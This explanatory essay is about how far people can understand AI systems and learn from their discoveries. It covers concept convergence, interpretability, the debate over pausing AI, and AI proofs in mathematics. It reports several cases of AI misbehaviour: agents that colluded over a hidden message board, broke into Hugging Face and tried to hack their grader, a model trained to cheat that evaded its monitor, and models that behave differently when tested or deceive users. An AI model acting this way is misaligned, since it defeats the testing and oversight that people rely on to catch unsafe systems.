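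Researchers now have a good deal of evidence on whether AI models converge on the same concepts. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that models represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable, even if one has learned only from pictures and another only from text. In their main test, a vision model processes 1,024 images and a language model processes the captions. For each image-caption pair, the researchers list the ten other pairs that each model represents most similarly, and count how many are on both lists.

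Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated this with one pair of models and found an overlap of 13.5 per cent, against about 1 per cent by chance. When they searched for neighbours among 15 million items instead, the overlap fell to 0.8 per cent. With so many items to choose from, the vision model might match a photo of a car with photos of cars in the same pose, while the language model matches its caption with captions about the same make. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share broad categories but not fine distinctions. They also found that newer, stronger language models no longer agree better with vision models.

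A list of ten is a much stricter test with 15 million items than with a thousand, so some fall in overlap was likely. When Koepke and colleagues lengthened the list to 1 per cent of the items, the overlap stayed about the same. This supports their reading, because the remaining agreement is coarse.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) tests whether larger models score as more similar just because they have more activations and layers to compare. It corrects for this by shuffling the captions, so that they no longer match the images, and measuring how much similarity remains. After the correction, the correlation between similarity and language ability dropped from 0.86 to 0.45 for one measure of overall structure, but stayed near 0.85 for shared neighbours. The correction may remove too much, however. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues,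 2026) shows that the result can depend on picking the best-matching layers before correcting. When fixed layers were compared instead, similarity in overall structure still rose with the size of the language model. Shi, Han and colleagues consider the question open.

Some of the similarity may have little to do with learning about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random parameters scored 0.864 on a common measure of similarity, while trained ones scored only 0.612, so the models' shared design probably accounts for much of the similarity. But the comparison is hard to interpret, because Gröger and colleagues found that this kind of measure gives inflated scores.

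Two AI models could also agree with each other and both be alien to us, so direct comparisons with people matter more. They are mixed:

- *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) finds that language models capture human judgements of similarity and category quite well.
- *The Grounding Gap* (2026) compared the kinds of properties that people and 21 models associate with words. For abstract words, the best models correlated with people at about 0.33, while people correlated with each other at about 0.91. Larger models were not reliably closer.
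- *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) looked at the rules that people and models gave for solving visual puzzles. People more often mentioned objects, and models more often mentioned individual grid cells, rows and columns, even when both had the right answer.

AI systems seem to share many of our everyday categories, which is enough for them to talk to us. The evidence is weakest for unusual or abstract concepts, which are the ones people would most need help with. Hewitt and colleagues add that people still cannot explain why changing one meaningless word in a prompt sometimes changes the answer drastically.

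### AI as a teacher

Perhaps AI can teach people the concepts they lack. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* that a model should work out what its user knows and where the user is confused, as a good tutor does, and use this to help the user understand the model accurately. They imagine a chess system that notices that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positions, then sets puzzles that lead gradually to an idea no human has had. The AlphaZero project taught its grandmasters without this kind of conversation.

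Talking to a model is only useful if its answers are true. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check some of them. As in the tiramisu experiment, the researchers trained a new word for Gemma, using examples of a concept such as flattery or one-sentence answers. On average over seven concepts, the word closed 92 per cent of the gap between Gemma's usual answers and the examples. The researchers then asked Gemma what each word meant and tested its description by putting it in the prompt in place of the word. The descriptions closed 83 per cent of the gap on average.

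A model can use a concept much better than it can describe it. One word made Gemma use "like" far more often and closed the whole gap, but Gemma's description of the word closed only 32 per cent. Another word stood for one-sentence answers, and Gemma offered "lack" as one of its synonyms. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request also shortened answers from Gemini, a larger Google model. Because "lack" sounds like the wrong synonym, judging whether the explanation sounded sensible would not have revealed this effect.

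However, people had chosen all seven concepts in advance, so the researchers already knew what a correct description would be. Their check tests whether a description produces the right behaviour, but a person might understand that description no better than they understand "lack". Whether models' explanations are faithful in general is a separate and harder question.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the main weakness of their proposal is its reliance on a cooperative model. A deceptive model could teach its user a false picture of itself. When a lot depends on catching deception, they therefore recommend other methods that examine the model directly. They also suggest questioning a model while researchers alter its activations, because a lying model would have to keep its story consistent with changes it did not choose. This might expose some lies, but they present it only as an idea.

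### Reliability without understanding

The last argument is that people don't need to understand AI very well. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who wrote *AI as Normal Technology* with Arvind Narayanan, told VentureBeat that interpretability is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for safe behaviour. He warns against a "fallacy of inscrutability", the belief that people cannot responsibly use or regulate a system unless they fully understand its internals. We judge most technologies by whether they work reliably under real conditions. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, goes further, arguing that interacting with a system from the outside is necessary and sufficient for trusting it.

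The philosopher Alex John London made a similar case about medicine in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and researchers are still unsure why lithium steadies people's moods. Evidence that the drugs worked was a good enough reason to prescribe them. London thinks doctors should likewise prefer an accurate diagnostic system to a less accurate one whose diagnoses they can explain.

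The usual reply is that tests cover only the situations tested. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) asks whether a model that predicts well will also work in deployment. A pneumonia study from the 1990s shows why it might not. Researchers trained several models on hospital records to predict which patients would die, and one model learned that asthma *lowered* the risk. This was true in the records because hospitals gave asthma patients more intensive care, but sending those patients home because of this pattern could have killed them. More tests on similar records would have confirmed the pattern. The researchers noticed the problem because that model consisted of rules they could read. They decided not to use a more accurate neural network, since it might have learned the same thing without anyone being able to tell.

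Rare failures are difficult to rule out even when the tests resemble real use. If a system fails with probability *p*, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. So after 3,000 tests with no failures, you can be 95 per cent confident that the system fails less than once in 1,000 uses. That would be fine for suggesting recipes, but a system that handles a million requests a day could still fail nearly 1,000 times a day. If one failure in a million would be a disaster, you would need about three million tests with no failures to be equally confident that the rate is lower than that.

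The comparison with drugs also fails in one important way, because a capable AI model, unlike aspirin, can sometimes detect that it is being tested and may behave differently when it is not. If it does, more tests of the same kind would not help much, but knowing something about the process inside the model could.

Kapoor's partial answer is to rely less on testing a model in advance and more on controlling what it can do. He points out that a model is only as powerful as the connections to the world that people give it, and he favours filters and verifiers that check each output, which can work even in situations nobody anticipated. The clearest example is the proof checker Lean, which checks a proof equally well whether the model that wrote it is honest, deceptive or broken. But most of what people want from AI has no such checker. No program can confirm that a business plan is sound or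 that a new model is safe to release, so somebody still has to judge the reasons for the plan or the release.

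## The case for and against slowing down

People who judge whether a new model is safe to release could presumably do so better with more time to study it. How much better depends on how they use the time and whether they can learn what they need to know from existing models. Some people want developers to stop until somebody understands these systems. Senior figures at Anthropic and OpenAI want to slow down without stopping. Others think a pause would do little to improve understanding and might delay it.

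### Stopping until people understand

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories complained that companies were racing to build minds that even their creators could not understand, predict or reliably control. They asked all developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They wanted developers to use the time to agree on safety rules, which outside experts would audit. Developers would also redirect research towards making existing systems more accurate, interpretable and aligned (trying to do the right thing by human standards), though the signatories didn't claim that anyone could understand GPT-4 in six months.

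No major developer stopped. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has worked on AI risk for over two decades, refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. He wrote in *Time* that researchers had needed sixty-odd years to build the AI of 2023, and that making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares call for an international ban. They argue that developers cannot choose which goals a system ends up with, because they grow it instead of designing it, and that nobody would get a second try with a superintelligence.

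Yudkowsky and Soares admire interpretability research but don't expect it to be enough. If a tool catches a model planning to deceive its developers, they learn that they have a problem, but not how to build a model without it. They could keep training until the warnings stop, but that might only train the model to plan in ways the tool can't detect. A pause would therefore have to produce something more like a mature engineering science. One route Yudkowsky and Soares suggest is to use biotechnology to make people more intelligent, so that the researchers who eventually try again make fewer mistakes.

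The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". Its signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement is about 30 words long, sets no deadline and doesn't mention interpretability. Scientists who disagree about whether safety requires looking inside a model would probably also disagree about whether the second condition had been met, so the ban could last a very long time.

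The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a more detailed plan, which consists mostly of very slow development after an initial halt. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. The two countries would then negotiate a slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Lifland doesn't think anyone is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence. Thomas Larsen, also of the project, suggests in Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so", not a single year. In the group's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, as Rodriguez and Cox describe it, superintelligence arrives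 in 2040, after a decade of cautious alignment work under a verified deal.

A halt has one clear advantage over a modest slowdown, which is that it could give researchers time to finish studying the newest model before a more capable one replaces it. Suppose that a thorough study of a new model takes 18 months and that a more capable model arrives every six months. By the time researchers finish, the model they studied is three generations old. If developers slow down to one new model a year, researchers are still a generation behind. They catch up only if the gap between models grows to about 18 months. This example is too pessimistic in one respect, because what researchers learn from one model can make the next one quicker to study.

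### Slowing down without stopping

In April 2025 Amodei compared AI progress to a bus that people could steer but not stop. He wanted democracies to gain a lead of a year or two by restricting China's access to advanced chips, and to use part of that lead to work on interpretability. If democracies and China reached the most powerful systems at the same time, he expected their rivalry to make any slowdown essentially impossible. His plan would not have required anything of American companies until democracies had that lead.

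By September 2026, Amodei wanted the AI companies themselves to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. One is that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is getting better at building its successors. The other is that OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models. *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* (Vonk, 2026) reports that outside investigators counted about 1,200 agents that had found a way to communicate through a message board not intended for them. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and 700 of them joined the attack. They were trying to hack the program that graded their work, which nobody had asked them to do. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet.

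Amodei still thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time could not act coherently on their own or deceive people significantly. Studying their alignment would have been like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. He considers today's models an almost endless source of insight, and believes that even an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

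The comparison with bacteria is fair for deception, since researchers can't study a behaviour that no model shows, but it is less fair for interpretability. Amodei's own 2025 essay describes how researchers found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model from 2024. That model was probably no more capable than GPT-4, so a pause on the terms of the 2023 letter would not have prevented the work. Even in biology, researchers worked out how genes switch on and off largely by experimenting on bacteria.

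Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, lists the four uses that Amodei has in mind for the extra time:

- "Operational excellence" covers monitoring models, confining them securely, and fixing faulty data and training tasks.
- Alignment means training models to behave well.
- Interpretability, which he compares to an fMRI scan of a brain, could in his view improve a great deal in one or two years of focused effort.
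- Testing and evaluation needs a wider range of tests, because more capable models get better at appearing aligned while hiding problems.

In 2025 Amodei wanted more time mainly for interpretability, which is now one of four items on his list. This change seems a reasonable response to the Hugging Face incident, since better confinement might have stopped those agents even if nobody understood their activations. But it also means a year of pacing might make operations much safer while producing only modest progress in understanding.

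Ball objects that all four kinds of work produce knowledge for the company and not for its users. Anthropic's researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that it could cheat on, then gave it a hard proof to write while a monitor checked for cheating. The model tried to get around its restrictions in 38 per cent of sessions with one prompt and 86 per cent with a more aggressive one, compared with 0 and 2 per cent before the training. Ball found no warning about such behaviour in the security guide for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The complaint is partly unfair, because Anthropic published the experiment, and Ball accepts that the experiment doesn't show that the models on sale behave this way. Still, extra time could greatly improve specialists' understanding without doing much for everyone else's.

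By November Amodei was willing to propose laws, but not a halt. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits will be great, and that people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that people can't build it safely. The benefits are personal to him because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that the right choices can make the risks very small.

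His legislation would have five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside each company, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and limits on the pace of frontier development generally. The speed limit is the most concrete. For 60 to 90 days after finishing a significantly more capable model, a company could not use it to improve future models. As an experiment, Anthropic will observe a waiting period of 14 days. Lifland used a forecasting model to estimate how much time such measures would gain:

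| Measure | Median delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Median delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Lifland also estimates that postponing one pretraining run (the first and largest stage of training) by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days if other research continued. All these figures are very uncertain. Those for the longer waiting period are based on the generous assumptions that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

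If the estimates are roughly right, the waiting period provides much less than the year or two that Amodei wants. The rest would have to come from his other proposals, such as letting the government block the training of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. But waiting periods may help people understand AI more than the table suggests, because evaluators could study each new model before it began to influence the next one.

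Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is much less patient. He had already compared Amodei to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes slowing to 50, when the only safe thing is to stop. After the November essay, he changed the 50 to 85. The comparison is persuasive if there is a cliff nearby and you can't learn where it is by driving on. Amodei would presumably reply that developers can foresee some of the danger, and that they have competitors.

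Pachocki of OpenAI hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies have shared "safety bars", standards that a developer would have to meet before continuing. Outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce them. He doesn't specify how long the slowdowns would last. His plan relies on AI to help people understand AI, because he wants people to use increasingly automated research to develop new methods of alignment and monitoring.

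OpenAI is steering its research towards recursive self-improvement. Pachocki believes that this is the only way to stay at the frontier, but he doesn't say that the field as a whole should greatly speed up such research. A company may sincerely want everyone to slow down and still think that if it slowed down alone, it would lose its place and achieve little else. This is why Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to coordinate, with the government's help where the law makes that difficult.

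### Carrying on

Nora Belrose made perhaps the best-known case against a pause in 2023, while leading interpretability research at EleutherAI, a non-profit group. Belrose pointed out that before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, safety researchers had nothing resembling a general AI to experiment on. They worked mostly on theory, much of which turned out to have little to do with modern neural networks. Belrose expected a pause to bring those conditions back, stalling progress and leaving researchers with plausible but false ideas that they could not refute by experiment.

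Pachocki's essay supports part of this, even though he wants to slow down. He writes that progress on alignment has generally been closely tied to progress in AI, and gives two examples. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer, was key to the early AI assistants. Monitoring a model's chain of thought became possible only once models reasoned in words. He also thinks that, without help from more powerful AI, researchers are unlikely to soon develop a satisfactory theory of generalisation, which would explain how a model will behave in situations unlike its training.

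If development paused today, however, researchers would still have current models, which are far more capable than anything Belrose could study in 2023, so the pause would not recreate the conditions of 2019. The argument applies now only if people would soon run out of useful things to learn from existing models, or if the lessons would not hold for stronger ones. The Hugging Face incident is some evidence for the second possibility. It helped change Amodei's mind, and he says the models of 2023 could not have behaved that way.

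Stronger AI could greatly speed up research into understanding AI. Suppose a research programme would take six years with today's models and two with their successors. Continuing development would seem to save four years, but people would spend those two years working with a system they did not yet understand, and they would have to work out whether its help was honest.

Belrose also counted human feedback as real progress in alignment. Critics replied that feedback makes a model play a nicer character without revealing its actual goals. Later in 2023, in *AI is easy to control*, Belrose and Quintin Pope argued that neural networks are "white boxes" because developers can inspect and adjust every parameter, which nobody can do with a brain. This access is a big practical advantage for changing a model's behaviour, but a person can't understand a model just by reading its parameters, which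 can number a trillion.

A pause could also make the models that follow it harder to understand. Suppose developers normally quadruple the computing power used for their largest training run each year. If they stop for two years while factories keep making chips, they might then jump to 16 times as much, and researchers would never see the model in between. This is a good argument against a pause that ends on a fixed date. It is weaker against the *Statement on Superintelligence* or *Plan A*, because neither would let developers return to full speed just because a set time had passed.

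If one careful company pauses for longer than its lead, less careful ones will take the lead, and they may do less interpretability research or publish less of it. People would then understand the most capable systems less well than before. So a company or country's lead limits how long it can usefully pause alone. Lifland accepts this, and argues for an international deal because the American lead over China is much shorter than the many years he thinks alignment will take. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei responds to the worry about China by saying that there are other ways to restrain it, and that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

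Belrose thought a global pause was unlikely to happen and would be dangerous if it did. In a 2023 debate, Belrose put the chance of existential catastrophe from a failure of alignment at 1 to 2 per cent, and the chance that a successful global pause would lead to tyranny at roughly 30 to 40 per cent. On those estimates, a pause would add far more risk than it removed, even if it eliminated all the risk from AI. But the estimate for tyranny depends on how countries would enforce the pause. They could create a world body with military powers, but they could also rely on a treaty with inspections, and countries have inspected each other's nuclear programmes for decades without creating a world government.

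The last argument for carrying on is defence, which Pachocki considers the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly. AI models are becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, and people will need powerful, aligned AI to protect infrastructure and to counter rogue agents as they act. He warns against using this as an excuse for recklessness. The need for defence is a reason to build smarter AI before people understand it, but no reason to expect them to understand it better. Some of the defensive work also doesn't require new models. Pachocki says there is a narrow window in which to secure critical systems with the best models already available.

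### What divides them

Nobody here thinks that time is worth much by itself. Yudkowsky and Belrose, who agree on very little else, both expected a six-month pause to be inadequate. Most of them value interpretability, but none of them claims that it would be enough to make advanced AI safe. They also largely agree that a long pause by a single careful developer would achieve little. Much of the remaining disagreement is about facts:

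- **How much can people still learn from existing models?** If a great deal, a pause would give researchers plenty to do. If not, Belrose's "winter" becomes more likely.
- **Do lessons from today's models hold for stronger ones?** If they don't, people can understand stronger models only by building them. Belrose would take that as a reason to carry on, and Yudkowsky and Soares as a reason not to start.
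- **How long would it take to understand enough?** Amodei hopes that a year or two would help greatly, Lifland thinks in terms of many years, and Yudkowsky has suggested about thirty.
- **Can AI do much of the work of understanding AI?** Pachocki's plan depends on this, and on people being able to tell good AI research from research that merely looks good.
- **Could countries verify a slowdown?** If they could, a pause might last as long as the research needed. Otherwise it could safely last only about as long as the leading country's advantage.
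- **How likely is a catastrophe if development continues?** At 1 or 2 per cent, Belrose can reasonably worry more about the pause than about the AI. At 50 per cent, even a costly and badly enforced pause might be worth trying.

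## Can people learn what AI systems discover?

People might be able to learn what existing AI systems have discovered even without understanding the systems themselves. Board games have the longest record, because programs have been beating the best players at chess since 1997 and at Go since 2016.

### Chess

Google DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without human games to imitate. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero's activations for ideas that people didn't already have, then tried to teach those ideas to four grandmasters.

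Before it moves, AlphaZero explores a tree of possible continuations and settles on one. The researchers took its activations at each step of the chosen line, *z*⁺, and at the same step of a weaker line, *z*⁻. They then looked for a list of weights *v*, one for each activation, such that at every step

*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results. If the total stays higher along the chosen line, *v* may be measuring whatever led AlphaZero to choose it, such as more active pieces. The researchers favoured lists of mostly zero weights, because a concept should leave out irrelevant detail.

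This produces many candidates, so Schut and colleagues checked whether another program could learn each one. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the finished version's move in positions illustrating the concept. It studied some of those positions along with the finished version's moves, then tried others. Students improved much less when they studied random positions from AlphaZero's games instead. This teaching test removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. A second filter removed 27.1 per cent of the rest, because AlphaZero's games did not consistently account for them better than human games did, and left fewer than two in every hundred of the original candidates.

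Each grandmaster then attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred continuation, and finally attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. The paper reports percentages, which correspond to these scores:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
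| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

The grandmasters' combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. If the two sets of puzzles were equally hard, luck alone would produce a gap that large only a few times in a hundred. But nobody knows whether they were equally hard. The grandmasters also had no control group, as the student programs did, so some of the gain could have come from practice with this kind of puzzle. On the other hand, the scores may understate what the grandmasters learned, because they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one.

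In one puzzle, one grandmaster developed a bishop to its natural square, e3. AlphaZero first put it on g5, where Black would want to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the black king's defences, and in one continuation this lets White give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out ahead. After seeing the line, the grandmaster explained why provoking the pawn was clever. The same player had found none of AlphaZero's moves in the earlier puzzles for that concept, but found two of four in new ones.

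Teaching another concept, valuing space over material, went less well. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed its move in a different puzzle afterwards. Schut and colleagues suspect that people rely on rules of thumb, such as getting the king to safety early, while AlphaZero evaluates the same considerations anew in each position. If so, much of what AlphaZero has learned is when to break familiar rules, and strong players are well placed to learn that.

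The study shows that a few exceptional people can probably learn a few superhuman ideas. It provides little information about the other 98 per cent of the candidate ideas. Some may have been useless or already familiar, and others may have been too hard to teach.

### Go

The evidence from Go covers far more people but reveals less about what they understood. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. The study used a superhuman program to compare the chance of winning after each move with the chance after the moves the program would have made. This required generating 58 billion alternative patterns of play.

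Professional Go players began to make significantly better moves after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more moves that did not appear in earlier recorded games, and these new moves became associated with better decisions. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs encouraged players to abandon traditional strategies and explore new ones.

Copying could explain some of this. A player who memorises a program's opening will score well when a program evaluates the moves, even without knowing why they work. Memorised moves stop helping once the opponent does something unexpected, so players are unlikely to get through a whole game by copying, but a record of moves can't show how much they understood. Professionals can also improve overall while particular ideas stay obscure. For example, people have yet to grasp the concept behind AlphaGo's 37th move against Lee Sedol, if Hewitt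 and colleagues are right.

### Proofs that people can follow

A Go player can benefit from a good move without a full explanation of it, but in mathematics the explanation is a large part of what people want.

Until recently, AI systems had discovered little that people needed to catch up on. In 2025 Javier Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, on 67 mathematical problems. It slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of them and matched it on 36. Gómez-Serrano said an expert might have obtained any one of these results with a few months' work, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). The results of autumn 2026 were much bigger, and people have understood some of them far better than others.

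The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth flow can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* notes that only one of the seven problems had been solved before. At about the same time, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster released AI-assisted proofs of blowup for several related equations, including the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without internal friction.

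The idea behind Alpöge and Buckmaster's proofs is simple enough that Buckmaster could explain it by phone and the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) could then summarise it in a short post. You start with a smooth flow and add a small, fine ripple in one place. The flow amplifies the ripple exponentially until the ripple dominates, and at that point you add a still finer ripple on top. You repeat this until the flow blows up. The ripples hardly affect the larger flow. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed this approach over several years, so specialists already knew how to think about it.

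OpenAI's proof was harder to understand. Tao had warned five days earlier that a mainly AI-generated solution might appear in a form that "contaminates the problem as a source of further advances". The problem was valuable mostly for what people would learn by solving it, since engineers and weather forecasters already have good methods for simulating fluids and an answer would hardly change them. If someone publishes the answer without a clear explanation, mathematicians lose much of the incentive to work out an explanation themselves.

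Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that OpenAI's written proof does not correspond to the Lean proof that the computer checked. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but the check does not show that the written argument, which people would learn from, is correct.

On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster released a proof that Navier–Stokes flows can blow up with no outside force, and with Matei Coiculescu they did the same for the Euler equations. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked that day's results by how "digested" they were. He ranked the Euler proof as the most digested because people can read it. The Navier–Stokes paper needs rewriting, but its strategy is broadly clear. A computer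 finds an approximate flow that repeats the same pattern at ever smaller scales, and a rigorous argument shows that an exact solution lies close to it. Experts had expected a proof might go this way.

Number theorists had an even better experience with the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", which OpenAI proved in October. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs that make it equal zero) encode how the prime numbers are distributed. It states that all the zeros that matter have a real part of exactly ½. Mathematicians had long known that these real parts lie between 0 and 1, but could not show that they stay any fixed distance from 0 and 1. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the new result places them all between 1/8 and 7/8.

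Experts understood an AI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis within two weeks, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). The proof combined old concepts in unexpected ways, although experts had expected any such proof to need new ones. Alexander Dunn, one of the experts, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". So people learned why the result is true, and they gained a connection between known ideas that they can use again. Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł had pioneered some of the proof's techniques, which must have made it much easier for them to read. Radziwiłł says that most of the known consequences of the full Riemann hypothesis already follow from this weaker version.

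### Proofs that only machines have read

The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis is at the opposite extreme. Alpöge produced it with Anthropic's AI model Claude and released it on 20 November. It consists of 17.4 million lines of Lean. He also tried to produce a written version, which ran to more than 250,000 pages and would take 34 years to read at 20 pages a day. Romero (2026) quotes him calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop" in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

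People established within a day that the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis was correct. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes how dozens of people compiled the code and two programs confirmed that it proves the statement of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted. Several proof checkers, written independently in different programming languages, also accepted the proof. The communities say they look forward to work that will help explain the proof's new ideas.

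That work has barely begun. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Tao's first impression is that the proof uses the full power of modern arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, which connects number theory to other parts of mathematics. According to Torres, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio sees in it most of the number theory of the last 50 years, and Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, expects it to take years to distil the ideas. Alpöge worked on the proof with Claude for months, so, as Tao points out, other mathematicians at least have a human author to ask. By contrast, most of the results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt.

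The proofs that VP ≠ VNP are somewhere in between. Leslie Valiant's conjecture concerns two ways of turning a square grid of numbers into a single number. For a grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger grids, both combine the products you get by picking one number from each row and column. A 20-by-20 grid has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such products, but the determinant's minus signs allow shortcuts, and a standard method finds it with a few thousand multiplications. Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparably fast method.

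Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs of this on 23 November. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic's shows that the number of additions and multiplications must grow at least as fast as

exp(*c* (log *n*)^(4/3)) = *n*^(*c* (log *n*)^(1/3))

where *n* is the width of the grid and *c* is some positive constant. The power of *n* keeps growing, though very slowly, so the total eventually overtakes *n*², *n*¹⁰⁰ and every other fixed power. OpenAI's version has 5/4 in place of 4/3, so its bound is slightly weaker. The best known method takes about 2ⁿ steps, which leaves an enormous gap for someone to close.

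The next evening, Aaronson and some colleagues were still trying to take in these proofs over dinner when they learned of another OpenAI result. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, explains that the result shows how fast two *n*-by-*n* grids of numbers can be multiplied. The fastest possible method takes a number of steps that grows roughly like *n* to the power 9/4. Many of his colleagues had been extremely confident that the power was 2. Even before reading the proof, they can learn from the result not to spend years looking for a method with a power of 2.

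The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports Tao's warning that proofs, once scarce, could start arriving faster than people can review them. The dinner is a small example of this, but it is evidence about the pace of discovery, not about whether anyone could understand the proofs given a year to study them.

### What a machine check leaves open

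OpenAI's October release contained 722 papers, and people have not even finished checking what the accompanying Lean code proves. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard notes that about 290 of the theorems came with such code. In around 38 cases, the code neither states nor proves the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the theorem in its Lean file is only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, and Buzzard has no reason to think the remaining checks will fail.

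A mistake in the statement can be tiny. By Fermat's Last Theorem, *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 among the natural numbers and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will accept the false version as a statement but will reject any attempted proof, because no valid proof exists.

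Even before AI was involved, hardly anyone could claim to have grasped the whole proof of the classification of finite simple groups, because the human version runs to about 15,000 pages. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the rotations of a cube, and all finite groups are built from simple groups, much as whole numbers are built from primes. The classification lists all the finite simple groups, including 26 exceptions called the sporadic groups. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a formal version of the proof, which dozens of AI agents had produced in 24 days under the direction of its staff. Their work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

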